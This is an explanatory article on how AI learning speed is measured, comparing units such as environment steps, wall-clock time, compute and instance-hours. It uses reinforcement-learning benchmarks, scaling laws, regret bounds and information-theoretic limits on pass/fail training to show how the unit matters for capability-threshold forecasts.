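# Which unit of experience should AI capability thresholds count in?

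## What is a learning-speed claim, and what can it be counted in?

Learning speed is the gain in an AI system's measured performance divided by whatever the system used to make that gain. The divisor is the unit of experience. Researchers have used many units, including attempts at a task, single actions, elapsed hours, arithmetic operations, money, and the total running time of many copies. The choice matters for safety policy because AI companies and some laws set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer must put stronger safeguards in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' safety frameworks as if-then commitments, in which a developer states beforehand what it will do when its models reach a given level. Any forecast of when a model will reach that level depends on how fast models improve, and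 therefore on the unit the forecaster uses to measure learning speed.

The same training run can be measured correctly in several units. Suppose a thousand copies of an agent practise in a simulator for six hours of real time. The simulator runs at ten times real speed, and each attempt at the task lasts five simulated minutes. Added together, the copies run for 6,000 hours of real time and 60,000 hours of simulated time, or about 6.8 years, which is enough for 720,000 attempts. If each copy needs 10^13 arithmetic operations per second of real time, the whole run takes about 2.2 × 10^20 operations.

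The copies in this example learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the simulator responds, and a training program adjusts the agent so that actions that led to reward become more likely. An environment step is one action and the simulator's response to it, and an episode is one complete attempt at the task.

### Converting one unit into another

N is the number of copies, k is the simulator's speed-up over real time, T is the length of the run in hours, and L is the length of an episode in simulated hours (here 1/12). To count steps, compute and money, we also need f, the number of actions per simulated second; c, the number of operations per second for each copy; and p, the price of running one copy for an hour. The table uses f = 10 and p = $2 for illustration.

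| Unit | What it counts | Formula | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Hours on an ordinary clock, however many copies run | T | 6 hours |
| Instance-hours | One copy running for one hour | NT | 6,000 |
| Simulated experience | Time passing inside the task, summed over copies | kNT | 60,000 hours |
| Episodes | Complete attempts | kNT / L | 720,000 |
| Environment steps | Single actions and responses | 3,600 fkNT | 2.16 billion |
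| Compute | Arithmetic operations (FLOP) | 3,600 cNT | 2.16 × 10^20 |
| Money | Cost of running the copies | pNT | $12,000 |

Running extra copies multiplies every row in the table except clock time. A faster simulator multiplies only the rows that count what happens inside the simulator, at least if c and p stay the same. For scale, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a record score of 54.0% on Craftax, a survival game used as a benchmark, from an agent trained with 10^19 operations. The invented run uses about 22 times as many.

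The product kN, hours of practice per hour of waiting, has changed greatly in real research. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) collects figures for programs that learned Atari video games. DQN, an early system from 2015, trained on 200 million frames per game over 9.5 days. At 60 frames a second that is 38.6 days of play (Dorner's text has "38.6 hours", a slip), so kN was about 4. MuZero, from 2019, trained on 20 billion frames in 12 hours, which is a hundred times the practice in a nineteenth of the time. Those frames amount to more than ten years of play, so kN was roughly 7,700.

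The formulas rest on three assumptions, and real runs strain all of them.

Converting episodes to steps at a fixed rate assumes that episodes are equally long. This is true of some benchmarks. *Acme* (2020), which describes DeepMind's software for distributed reinforcement learning, gives 1,000 steps for every episode in one standard set of control tasks. For Atari, it only caps the length of test episodes, at 108,000 steps. Where an episode ends as soon as a robot falls over, a beginner gets through many more episodes in an hour than a skilled walker does, so the number of steps per episode rises as the agent improves. Even a step can be ambiguous. Atari agents usually repeat each chosen action for four frames, so the step counts in *Acme* are exactly a quarter of the frame counts that other Atari papers give.

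The formulas also treat k as a constant, but a learner spends time on learning as well as on practice. *FlashSAC* (2026), a paper on training robot controllers, splits wall-clock time into interaction time (running the simulator and storing the results) and update time (choosing actions and adjusting the agent). A simulator that runs at ten times real speed gives k = 10 only if the updates never delay it. Adding parallel copies of the environment can also slow training. In *FlashRFCL* (2026), the wall-clock time a robot learner needed to reach an 80% success rate fell as the number of parallel environments rose to about 1,024. Beyond that it rose again, in part because the simulator's throughput did not grow in proportion.

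Finally, the formulas assume that the copies pool their experience. If they never share anything, the example run produces a thousand agents with 60 hours of practice each, and no agent with 60,000 hours. Pooling can fall short even when the copies do share. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, with a standard method, using more copies produced data faster but the learner got less out of it.

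The size of a speedup can depend heavily on the unit it is counted in. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk over rough terrain, with 4,096 environments running in parallel. Their method, XSoma, reached its target in 0.77 minutes on four graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing). FastSAC, the fastest earlier method they tested, took 12.3 times as long on one GPU and needed about eight times as many environment steps. XSoma used 3.1 GPU-minutes (minutes multiplied by the number of GPUs), while FastSAC used about 9.5, or three times as many.

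The instance-hour is awkward here because the run comes to about 53 instance-hours if each robot counts as an instance, but one policy (the network that picks the actions) controls all 4,096 robots. The measured time also depends on when the clock starts. Bohlinger and Peters leave out start-up and compilation, which take 20 to 40 seconds if the compiled programs already exist and up to three minutes otherwise. That is a substantial omission for a 46-second run, though they subtract the same overhead from the rival methods.

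The table leaves out serial time, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Bohlinger and Peters observed that an earlier program, BlinkMimic, trained barely faster on a data-centre GPU than on a consumer one, because each round of training was a long chain of small operations that each had to wait for the one before. Spreading each operation over more chips does not shorten such a chain. They removed some of the operations and let data collection and learning run at the same time, each using slightly outdated results from the other. Their motion-tracking system, XMimic, needed about 10% more rounds of training because of the outdated results. Serial time depends on which steps need the results of which others, so N, k and T do not determine it.

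### Three things people call learning speed

The phrase can refer to improvement during training, to improvement within a single task, or to the pace at which successive models improve.

*Improvement during training* changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Reinforcement learning is one way to do this, and pretraining is another. Pretraining is the first and most compute-intensive stage in building a language model, in which the model learns patterns from huge amounts of text. It has no episodes, so developers count tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) or compute.

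Sample efficiency is the performance a learner reaches per environment step or training example. Dorner instead fixes a score and defines efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach that score. Dorner fixes the score because twice the score in a game may not mean twice the skill, whereas an algorithm that needs twice the samples for the same score is half as efficient.

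A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates performance to the resources used, so it also needs a unit. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) fits such curves for data and compute separately. Going over each sample more often lowers the amount of data a learner needs to reach a given score but, over most of the range, raises the compute. To put both on one scale, the paper uses a budget C + δD, where C is compute, D is data and δ is the amount of compute that one sample counts as. δ depends on the setting, and may be close to zero for samples from a simulator and large for samples from a physical robot.

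*Improvement within one task* happens without changing the model's weights. A language-model agent is a language model inside a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and access to a task. It can run a test, read the error, write itself a note and do better on the next try. Its test-time budget is the tokens, money or time it may use. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) defines learning speed in this sense, as the average score an agent gains in its first two hours on a task. It uses 18 tasks chosen because the models' first attempts were similarly poor, so that knowledge from training would distort the comparison less.

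*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) measures the same sort of improvement per token, in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. That count includes cached input, which is text the model has already processed and can reuse with little computation, so it is much higher than the number of newly processed tokens.

A rising best score does not prove that an agent is learning, because repeated independent attempts will eventually produce a better result by luck. Liu and colleagues calculate how much improvement luck alone would produce. Suppose one side makes ten independent attempts and the other makes one, all equally good on average. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the larger side wins with odds of ten to one, which corresponds to a 400-point lead on the Elo scale, the rating system from chess. Independent attempts therefore gain 400 Elo for every tenfold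 increase in tokens, whatever the task. The four agent systems they tested often beat that rate early on, but by the largest budgets all four had dropped below it in the results pooled across tasks.

*EdgeBench* is consistent with this, although Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher after one continuous 12-hour run (43.0) than in the best of six separate two-hour runs (36.1), averaged over 17 tasks. ByteDance Seed compared final scores, while Liu and colleagues compared the gain from the next stretch of work. An agent can be well ahead because of its early hours and still gain less from each further token than it would after a fresh start.

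*The pace across successive models* is measured per unit of calendar time and doesn't require any individual system to learn anything. Dorner found that the best sample efficiency on Atari doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the target score. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI agents, estimated that time horizons grew about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

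These meanings are easy to confuse. The headline result of *EdgeBench* is that agent learning speed doubles about every three months. Learning speed here is improvement within a task per two hours of running, and the doubling is from one model release to the next, measured in calendar months. (The three months come from a fitted trend. The first and last models alone, an eightfold rise in 221 days, would give a doubling time of about two and a half months.) The result does not mean that an agent left running for three months would learn twice as fast at the end.

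### What each unit is usually for

In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) explains that environment steps show how much interaction a method needed, while wall-clock time shows how long the training took. Bista advises reporting all the budgets.

Steps and episodes suit cases where trials are scarce. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) calls trials the biggest concern with physical robots, and Dorner explains that this is because machines that act in the real world are often fragile, slow or expensive. Drug trials and crash tests would be scarce in the same way, and more computing power would not supply more of them.

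Wall-clock time measures delay, which matters to a company waiting for a model or a regulator who has to respond before the next one arrives. Serial time measures how much of that delay would remain with unlimited hardware.

Compute and money measure resources. Token counts often stand in for compute when an agent works on a task, though a large model uses more operations per token than a small one. Forecasters also use effective compute, which multiplies compute by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same score with half the operations, each of its operations counts double.

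Instance-hours measure the amount of labour. The roughly 38,000 hours of agent activity behind *EdgeBench* are instance-hours. They add up to more than four years, but many runs went on in parallel, and the models tested had all come out within the previous year. A time horizon also measures labour, but it counts the hours a human would need for work the agent could do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against adding such hours up. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies, could divide them up and finish within the hour. An agent that spent an hour on each would still have put in 1,000 instance-hours.

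## Does the unit change which training method looks faster?

The unit often changes which method looks faster. In robot simulation, a method that needs many times more practice than another can still finish first, because simulated practice is quick and most of the other method's time goes to calculation. Practice on a physical robot is slower, so the order can reverse.

The training methods compared here differ in how they use old experience. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the standard choice for training robots in simulation, is on-policy, which means it learns only from actions that the current policy, or one very close to it, has chosen. It collects a batch of steps, adjusts the policy a few times and discards the batch. *Speeding Up SAC with Massively Parallel Simulation* (Shukla, 2025) explains that the calculation assumes the data show how the current policy behaves, which is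 no longer true after a few adjustments.

SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) is off-policy, meaning it can learn from steps taken by earlier versions of its policy. It stores its steps in a replay buffer and can reuse each one many times to train a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action in a given situation. TD-MPC2 also reuses stored steps, but it learns a model of how the environment responds as well and uses it to plan ahead.

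Reusing experience reduces the number of environment steps needed but requires more computation. Each adjustment of the network's weights is an update, and the updates-to-data ratio, written σ, is the number of updates per environment step. Shukla puts the usual range for SAC at 0.2 to 20. Raising σ helps only up to a point, because the critic learns partly from its own predictions and its errors can compound as updates accumulate.

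### The same runs in two rankings

In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, swinging up a pendulum and spinning a hinged object with a robot finger. They ran each method six times with different random seeds, on A100 GPUs. PPO used 2,048 parallel copies of the environment, while SAC and TD-MPC2 used one each, which are the common settings for these methods.

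SAC and TD-MPC2 generally reached strong performance first when progress was measured in environment steps, but PPO often did when it was measured in wall-clock time. Hamed and colleagues list the finger-spinning task among those where PPO lags most visibly in steps and also among those where it leads most visibly in time, although the two charts plot the same training runs.

The results are shown as learning curves, so there is no single figure for the size of the reversal. The times are estimated by multiplying the number of steps by the average time per step, measured over part of each run. The time charts highlight the best of the six runs, while the step charts show the average.

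The bigger limitation, which they acknowledge, is that PPO had 2,048 simulators and the other methods had one. The clock comparison is therefore between complete training set-ups and doesn't show whether reusing data is slow in itself. Robot developers usually vary the simulated masses, friction and so on during training so that the policy will work on a real machine. SAC and TD-MPC2 handled this variation about as well as PPO, which rules out difficulty with it as an explanation for PPO's popularity.

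### Where the reversal comes from

In an invented example, method A reaches the target score after 1 million steps with ten updates per step, while method B needs 20 million steps but makes only one update every ten steps. The computer performs 500 updates per second, and each method alternates between collecting steps and updating.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 1 million | 20 million |
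| Updates | 10 million | 2 million |
| Time spent updating | 5.6 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Collection time, simulator (100,000 steps per second) | 10 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| **Total with the simulator** | **5.6 hours** | **1.2 hours** |
| Collection time, robot (10 steps per second) | 28 hours | 23 days |
| **Total with the robot** | **33 hours** | **just over 23 days** |

A is 20 times as efficient as B when measured in steps, while B is five times as efficient as A when measured in updates. In wall-clock time, B is nearly five times as fast with the simulator, and A is about 17 times as fast with the robot. The two methods take the same time when the environment supplies about 1,190 steps per second. A laboratory would need roughly 119 of these robots, pooling their experience, to reach that rate. Running collection and updating at the same time lowers the break-even rate only slightly, to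 1,000 steps per second.

The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore advises choosing a method based on whether fresh interaction or clock time is the main constraint. The benefit of a reported speedup also depends on that constraint. Halving the number of updates A needs would halve its training time in the simulator but cut its time on the robot by only 8%. To use such a speedup in forecasting when AI systems will acquire a skill, a forecaster needs to know how quickly trials arrive in that domain. Trials of computer code can arrive about as fast as those in the simulator, unlike trials in a chemistry laboratory.

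### Can a method that reuses data also finish first?

Several groups have run SAC and related methods on the thousands of simulators that PPO normally uses, and cut the number of updates per step to match.

Shukla ran SAC with at least 1,024 simulators and σ of 0.02 or less, on four robot tasks with three runs each. SAC finished sooner than a tuned PPO on two of the harder tasks. On a third, in which a humanoid moves a box, SAC beat PPO when the simulators restarted their episodes at staggered times, but otherwise settled at a worse result. On the easiest task, picking up a cube, PPO was 50% faster.

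Results on humanoid robots favour reuse more strongly. *FastTD3* (2025) applies the same approach to TD3, a method closely related to SAC, and reports faster training than PPO for humanoid walking, particularly on rough terrain. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking controllers in 15 minutes on one consumer GPU, and PPO was well behind after the same time. The *FlashSAC* team tested its controllers on a physical humanoid. FlashSAC needed about 20 minutes of training for stable walking on flat ground, compared with about three hours for PPO. Climbing stairs took about four hours of training, compared with nearly 20 hours for PPO.

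These groups disagree about how much reuse is best for speed. Seo and colleagues found that more updates per round of simulation usually shortened training, and that slow simulation was often the bottleneck on uneven ground. *FlashSAC* reports that fewer updates shortened it. Network size may explain the difference. *FlashSAC* uses about 2.5 million weights, and puts earlier fast methods at around 0.2 million, so each of its updates achieves more but takes more compute. As in the invented example, each team did less of whatever was slow in its own set-up.

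Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) of ETH Zurich reported a contrary result in *Bridging the Gap*. They compared SAC and PPO on seven walking robots, giving each method 8,192 simulators. After several fixes, SAC matched PPO's reward on the four-legged robots and exceeded it on the humanoids, but it still took more wall-clock time. SAC made 200 updates for every 196,608 steps collected, while PPO made 20. SAC also needed larger networks and smaller adjustments at each update. Sabatini and colleagues call the time gap structurally difficult to eliminate.

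*FlashSAC* is good evidence that the gap is not inevitable, since its comparison also used a highly optimised PPO. But its large gains were on humanoids and dexterous hands. It was only slightly ahead on four-legged robots and simple grippers, which fits Shukla's result with the cube. PPO is still hard to beat on training time when the task is easy and the simulator is fast.

An algorithm's sample efficiency depends on how it is configured. With 1,024 simulators, *FlashSAC* makes two updates per 1,024 steps. With one simulator, it makes one update per step (σ = 1), which is 512 times as many. A claim about how much experience FlashSAC needs is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the configuration.

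σ is also a poor measure of compute, because it ignores the batch size, the number of stored steps that each update uses. *FlashSAC*'s σ is nearly twice that of the SAC in Zurich. But with batches of 2,048 it draws each stored step about four times on average, while the Zurich version, with batches of 8,192, draws each one about eight times.

### The frontier between data and compute

Rybkin and colleagues expressed the trade-off between steps and computation as formulas. They studied SAC and two related methods on 12 simulated control tasks.

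1. They fix a target score and train at several values of σ, choosing the best batch size and learning rate (the size of each adjustment) for each. Both should shrink as σ grows. With frequent updates, large batches lead the network to fit the stored data too closely, and a high learning rate leaves the critic less able to fit the targets it meets later in training.
2. They fit a curve to the number of steps needed, D(σ) = D_min + (β/σ)^α, where α and β are fitted constants. More updates per step reduce D, but never below D_min, the amount of experience the task requires however thoroughly the learner reuses it.
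3. They calculate compute as C(σ) ≈ 10 · N · B(σ) · σ · D(σ). N is the number of weights and B the batch size. The 10 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each stored step in an update.
4. Each value of σ now gives one pair of C and D. Plotted together, the pairs form a Pareto frontier, along which a developer can reduce one quantity only by increasing the other.
5. They choose the point on the frontier where the combined budget C + δD is lowest, δ again being the compute that one step counts as.

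For a simulated humanoid in OpenAI Gym, a standard set of tasks, their published constants imply about 650,000 steps and 3.4 × 10^14 operations at one update per step. At eight updates per step, they imply about 290,000 steps and 6.2 × 10^14 operations, which is 55% less data but about 80% more compute. Compute rises less than eightfold because the run is shorter and the best batch size is about half as large.

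Which setting needs the smaller budget depends on δ. Rybkin and colleagues chose values that imitate clock time, using 5 × 10^9 for OpenAI Gym. At that value, eight updates per step needs a smaller budget than one, about 2.1 × 10^15 compared with 3.6 × 10^15. For Isaac Gym, which runs many simulations at once on a GPU, they set δ to 10^4, which is 500,000 times lower. If the humanoid task used that value, the data term would almost vanish and one update per step would need the smaller budget. The two budgets are equal when δ is about 8 × 10^8. Accordingly, they tested one to eight updates per step in OpenAI Gym, but between one per 1,024 steps and one per 65,536 in Isaac Gym.

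The best σ also falls as the total budget grows. On two of the three benchmarks, the fitted exponent is −0.53, so a budget ten times as large needs about 3.4 times fewer updates per step. Comparing methods on a small budget may therefore favour heavier reuse than is best for a large project. Curves fitted to smaller budgets extrapolated correctly to the largest ones, but the networks were small and only one of the tasks came from Isaac Gym.

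The first study kept the size of the network constant. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, varied it, which gives a developer two ways to turn compute into lower data needs. Their formula adds a term for the number of weights:

D(σ, N) = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

The second and third terms shrink separately, so using all the extra compute to reduce one leaves the other large. In their tests, putting it all into more updates required 26% more data on average than the best split, and putting it all into a bigger network required 11% more. They suggest enlarging the network and raising σ only mildly as a starting point, though the best split differs between tasks.

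Two runs with equal compute and equal data can also take different amounts of time if one makes more updates and the other trains a wider network. Updates have to happen one after another, but most of the extra work in a wider network can happen in parallel.

Fu and colleagues also found that large batches hurt small networks but helped large ones. At eight updates per step, the best batch size varied about 40-fold across network sizes. They trace this to the targets that the critic learns from, which the critic itself helps to produce. A small network cannot keep different situations apart, so correcting its estimate for one disturbs its estimates for others, and a large batch pushes it more firmly in the wrong direction. To test this, they trained an additional critic to copy the targets without influencing them. When a small network supplied the targets, the additional critic predicted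 poorly on unseen data even if it was large.

The two papers count compute differently. The first multiplies by batch size, as the formula above shows. The second leaves batch size out, on the grounds that a GPU processes a batch in parallel, so a bigger batch takes hardly any more time. Doubling the batch size would therefore double a run's compute under the first paper's method but leave it unchanged under the second's.

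### What a decade-old trend measured

These problems also affect trends in sample efficiency. Dorner estimated how long sample efficiency takes to double, using published learning curves mostly from 2015 to 2020. Besides the Atari figures, the estimates are 5 to 24 months for simulated robots whose controllers receive exact positions and speeds, and 4 to 9 months for those whose controllers work from images.

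Over roughly the same period, researchers gave their agents far more experience. The number of frames per game in the largest Atari projects grew from 200 million to 90 billion, doubling about every seven months. The best median score doubled about every 12 months when there was no limit on frames, and about every 23 months when agents had only 200 million. Dorner infers that roughly half the progress came from using more samples, and the rest from better algorithms and more compute.

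The trend leaves out the extra compute behind some of the savings in samples. Researchers later made Rainbow, a 2017 Atari-playing program, more than ten times as sample-efficient on small amounts of data by retuning it, chiefly to update the network more often. One such version used 32 times the compute per sample. With a tenfold saving in samples, that would still mean about three times the total compute, so the change would be a large improvement measured in samples but a step backwards measured in compute.

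Dorner also counts only the final training run. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 used much more experience during development, and retraining the finished design took less than a third as long as the original effort. The study does not cover physical robots or transfer from simulation to reality, which is where sample efficiency matters most. The fastest trends also cannot continue for long. If the trend for a simulated walker did, the walker would reach a moderate score from a single sample within six and a half years.

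### Contests that fix one resource

Training contests have to specify the unit in their rules, and different rules have produced different winners. Dorner cites DAWNBench, a contest to train an image classifier to a set accuracy. Between October 2017 and September 2018, one entry cut the training cost by a factor of 184 (or perhaps 88, depending on which early entry is the baseline). Another cut the training time by a factor of 808, from more than ten days to 18 minutes, but reduced the cost only about ninefold.

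The difference between two language-model contests is closer to the difference between PPO and SAC. Both contests are based on NanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source program for training language models. The NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan started in 2024, fixes the hardware at eight H100 GPUs and sets a target for how well the model must predict unseen web text. The shortest training time wins. METR has used this contest to put a price on human and agent effort. NanoGPT Slowrun, which the research group Q Labs launched in 2026, fixes the training data at 100 million tokens, and the model with the lowest prediction error wins. One version has no compute limit.

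Speedrun entrants have plenty of text, so they rarely need to repeat any. They save time by using lower-precision arithmetic and having the model look back over shorter stretches of text. Slowrun entrants go over the same text many times. They train models that would normally be far too large for so little data, use strong penalties to keep the models from memorising it, and combine the predictions of several models. Most of these techniques would make a speedrun much slower. Both groups do use some of the same techniques, notably Muon, a rule for updating the weights that speedrun entrants made popular.

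## How much does an agent learn from one episode?

Episodes vary in how much experience they provide. An episode can last ten steps or a million, and it can end with only a pass or fail, or with a full account of what went wrong. An agent that nearly always fails may learn nothing from an episode.

Even the length of an episode depends on what one counts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which the agent changed the outside world only twice, by renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also stretch a task from the 20 operations it needs to 80. In language-model training, an episode ends when the model produces an end marker. Its length therefore depends on the policy, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, and can change as training goes on.

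### Do longer tasks take more episodes?

Theorists have studied this question on small, fully specified tasks. Such a task has S states (the situations the agent can be in) and A actions to choose from in each. An episode lasts H steps, and H is known as the horizon. At the start the agent doesn't know where each action leads or what reward it brings, but it observes both after every step. Its regret over K episodes is the total reward it loses by not having used the best policy from the beginning:

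Regret(K) = (V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_K)

V* is the average total reward that the best policy earns in an episode, and V₁, V₂ and so on are the averages for the policies the agent used. If the best policy averages 0.9 and the agent's current one averages 0.6, the episode adds 0.3 to the regret.

With H = 1, the agent sees a state, picks one action and collects its reward. Theorists call this a contextual bandit. Finding a policy within ε of the best takes about SA/ε² episodes, because there are SA state-action pairs to try, and estimating the average reward of each to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples.

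Longer tasks seem likely to need more episodes. In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal's *Open Problem* asked whether anyone could prove this. They conjectured that the number of episodes must grow at least as fast as SAH/ε², so a task ten times as long would need ten times as many, even if the total reward in an episode cannot exceed 1.

That cap on the reward matters a great deal. Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound that grows with SAH²/ε² when longer episodes can earn more total reward. With S = 10, A = 5 and 1,000 steps worth up to one point each, coming within 0.1 points of the best policy would take about 5 billion episodes by this formula. Coming within 100 points, a tenth of the maximum, would take about 5,000, the same number as coming within 0.1 points on a one-step task. The H² appears because a fixed error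 in points is a smaller fraction of the maximum reward on a longer task, and so demands more precision.

*Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?* (Wang et al., 2020) refuted the conjecture with a method whose episode count grows only with the logarithm of H. The method is not practical, because its episode count also grows with S⁵A⁴/ε³, which is over 60 billion in the same small example, and its running time is exponential.

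Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, gave a method that runs in reasonable time and has a regret of order √(SAK) + S²A, again with only logarithmic dependence on H. Dividing by K gives the average loss per episode, which falls to about ε once K reaches

SA/ε² + S²A/ε.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term, SA/ε², is 5,000 episodes when S = 10, A = 5 and ε = 0.1. The S²A/ε term adds another 5,000, but it matters less as the target gets stricter. At ε = 0.01, the two terms are 500,000 and 50,000 episodes. The table uses only the leading term.

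| | H = 10 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes, same rules at every step | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Steps, same rules at every step | 50,000 | 5 million |
| Episodes, different rules at each step | 50,000 | 5 million |
| Steps, different rules at each step | 500,000 | 5 billion |

If the rules stay the same, making the task a hundred times longer adds almost nothing to the number of episodes needed but multiplies the number of steps by about a hundred. (The logarithm grows, but only by about half.) *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removed even the logarithm, though with a much worse dependence on S, A and ε. This would help a clinical trial in which each patient is one episode, but would do little for a developer who pays for every step of a simulator.

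Length matters so little because a longer episode gives the agent more chances to observe the same rules. In 1,000 steps through ten states, it visits each state 100 times on average. If each step has its own rules, what the agent observes at one step doesn't help it learn the rules at the others. Zhang and colleagues note that regret must then rise by a factor of √H, which multiplies both the number of episodes and the number of steps needed by H.

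Language-model agents learn in very different conditions from these small tasks. Their state is all the text so far, so they almost never see the same state twice, and in training they often get one score at the end instead of a reward after each step. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) analyses learning from a single final score. It presents a method that works for a broad class of tasks, although the number of episodes in its guarantee grows with H³. It also describes a two-step task in which the number of episodes needed grows roughly with d² when there is a reward after each step, but exponentially in d when there is only a final score, where d is the number of unknown quantities in the reward.

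So an episode's length alone does not determine how hard it is to learn from. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training methods assign credit to individual actions, likewise finds no universal multiplier for horizon. A final score does not show which decisions in an episode mattered, and how much noise this adds as the number of decisions grows depends on the task and the training method.

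### How much can a pass or a fail tell the model?

Much of the reinforcement learning (RL) that developers now apply to language models uses a program to check the final answer and return a pass or a fail. Information theory puts a ceiling on what that result can convey. If the model passes with probability p, one result carries on average

I(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

At a 50% success rate, a pass/fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information, the maximum. At 1%, a pass carries 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts, while each failure carries about 0.014 bits because the model was almost certain to fail. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

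The formula does not include the length of the attempt, so the information per token falls as attempts get longer.

| Tokens per episode | Bits per million tokens at 50% success | At 1% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 81 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 8 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.08 |

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford drew attention to this decline in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, a model learns from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but much of the text is predictable, and Ord estimates that a token conveys about 3 bits for most of training. A million tokens of pretraining would then provide about 3 million bits.

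For RL, Ord started from the length of published reasoning. The first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a competition maths problem, and a later version about 23,000. That gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guessed that OpenAI's o3 model produced about a million tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per million. He concluded that the shift from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, and that the factor will grow as developers train on longer tasks. He quoted the writer Steve Newman's observation that training on month-long projects would yield one bit of learning per month.

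Clock time already limits how agents can be trained on very long tasks. *KLong* (2026) reports that one complete attempt can take more than 12 hours, which makes RL on whole tasks infeasible. The developers instead start with short time limits and raise them in stages.

Ord's arithmetic gives a sound upper limit, and he presents it only as that. A model may learn less than the maximum from either pretraining or RL. A score for partial success can carry more than one bit, and much of what a model learns in pretraining, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, is of little use. Ord's best guess is that RL can still make a model very good at the tasks it practises, but that the shortage of information will limit its breadth. If so, developers should see fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared in models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4.

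In a follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published benchmark results to estimate returns on compute directly. Matching the gain from using 100 times more compute when a model is used typically took 10,000 times more RL compute. As Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out, Ord's estimate rests on thin data. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls quickly.

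### How little information is enough?

Large gains in skill can come from very few bits. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines used the same counting argument to predict how small a change to a model RL requires. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. In one experiment, the team trained a model on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run could supply at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The smallest version of LoRA adds 3 million weights to that model, which should be more than enough to store that information.

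As predicted, the smallest LoRA did as well in RL as training all 8 billion weights. In supervised training, where every token carries information, small LoRAs ran out of capacity on large datasets. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by RL without worked examples, the same calculation gives about 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million attempts.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) added 13 numbers to a model, occupying 26 bytes, and trained only those on 7,500 school maths problems. The model's score rose from 76% to 91%, while supervised training with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The results of the run's 90,000 attempts could have carried up to 90,000 bits, but the trained numbers can hold only 208 bits.

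Some of that gain may have little to do with mathematics. In a second experiment with different settings, the same model started at 88% on these problems, and training 13 numbers raised it to 92%. The improvement on harder tests is more convincing. Averaged over six benchmarks, training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole model. Morris and colleagues suggest that RL needs so little capacity because its signal is sparse but clean. Features that matter for success correlate with the reward, and irrelevant ones average out over repeated attempts. A worked solution doesn't mark which details matter, so a model trained to copy it has to store the irrelevant ones too.

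The blog essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes a similar reply to Ord. Pretraining supplies an enormous number of bits, but most concern the next word and have little bearing on whether the model can complete a task, while the single bit from a pass or fail is entirely about completing the task. The essay's main evidence is that supervised training on a model's own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though it grades every token, as pretraining does. Part of this may have a simpler explanation, based on I(p). The only new information in a successful attempt the model wrote itself is that it passed, so supervised training has no more information to work with than RL does.

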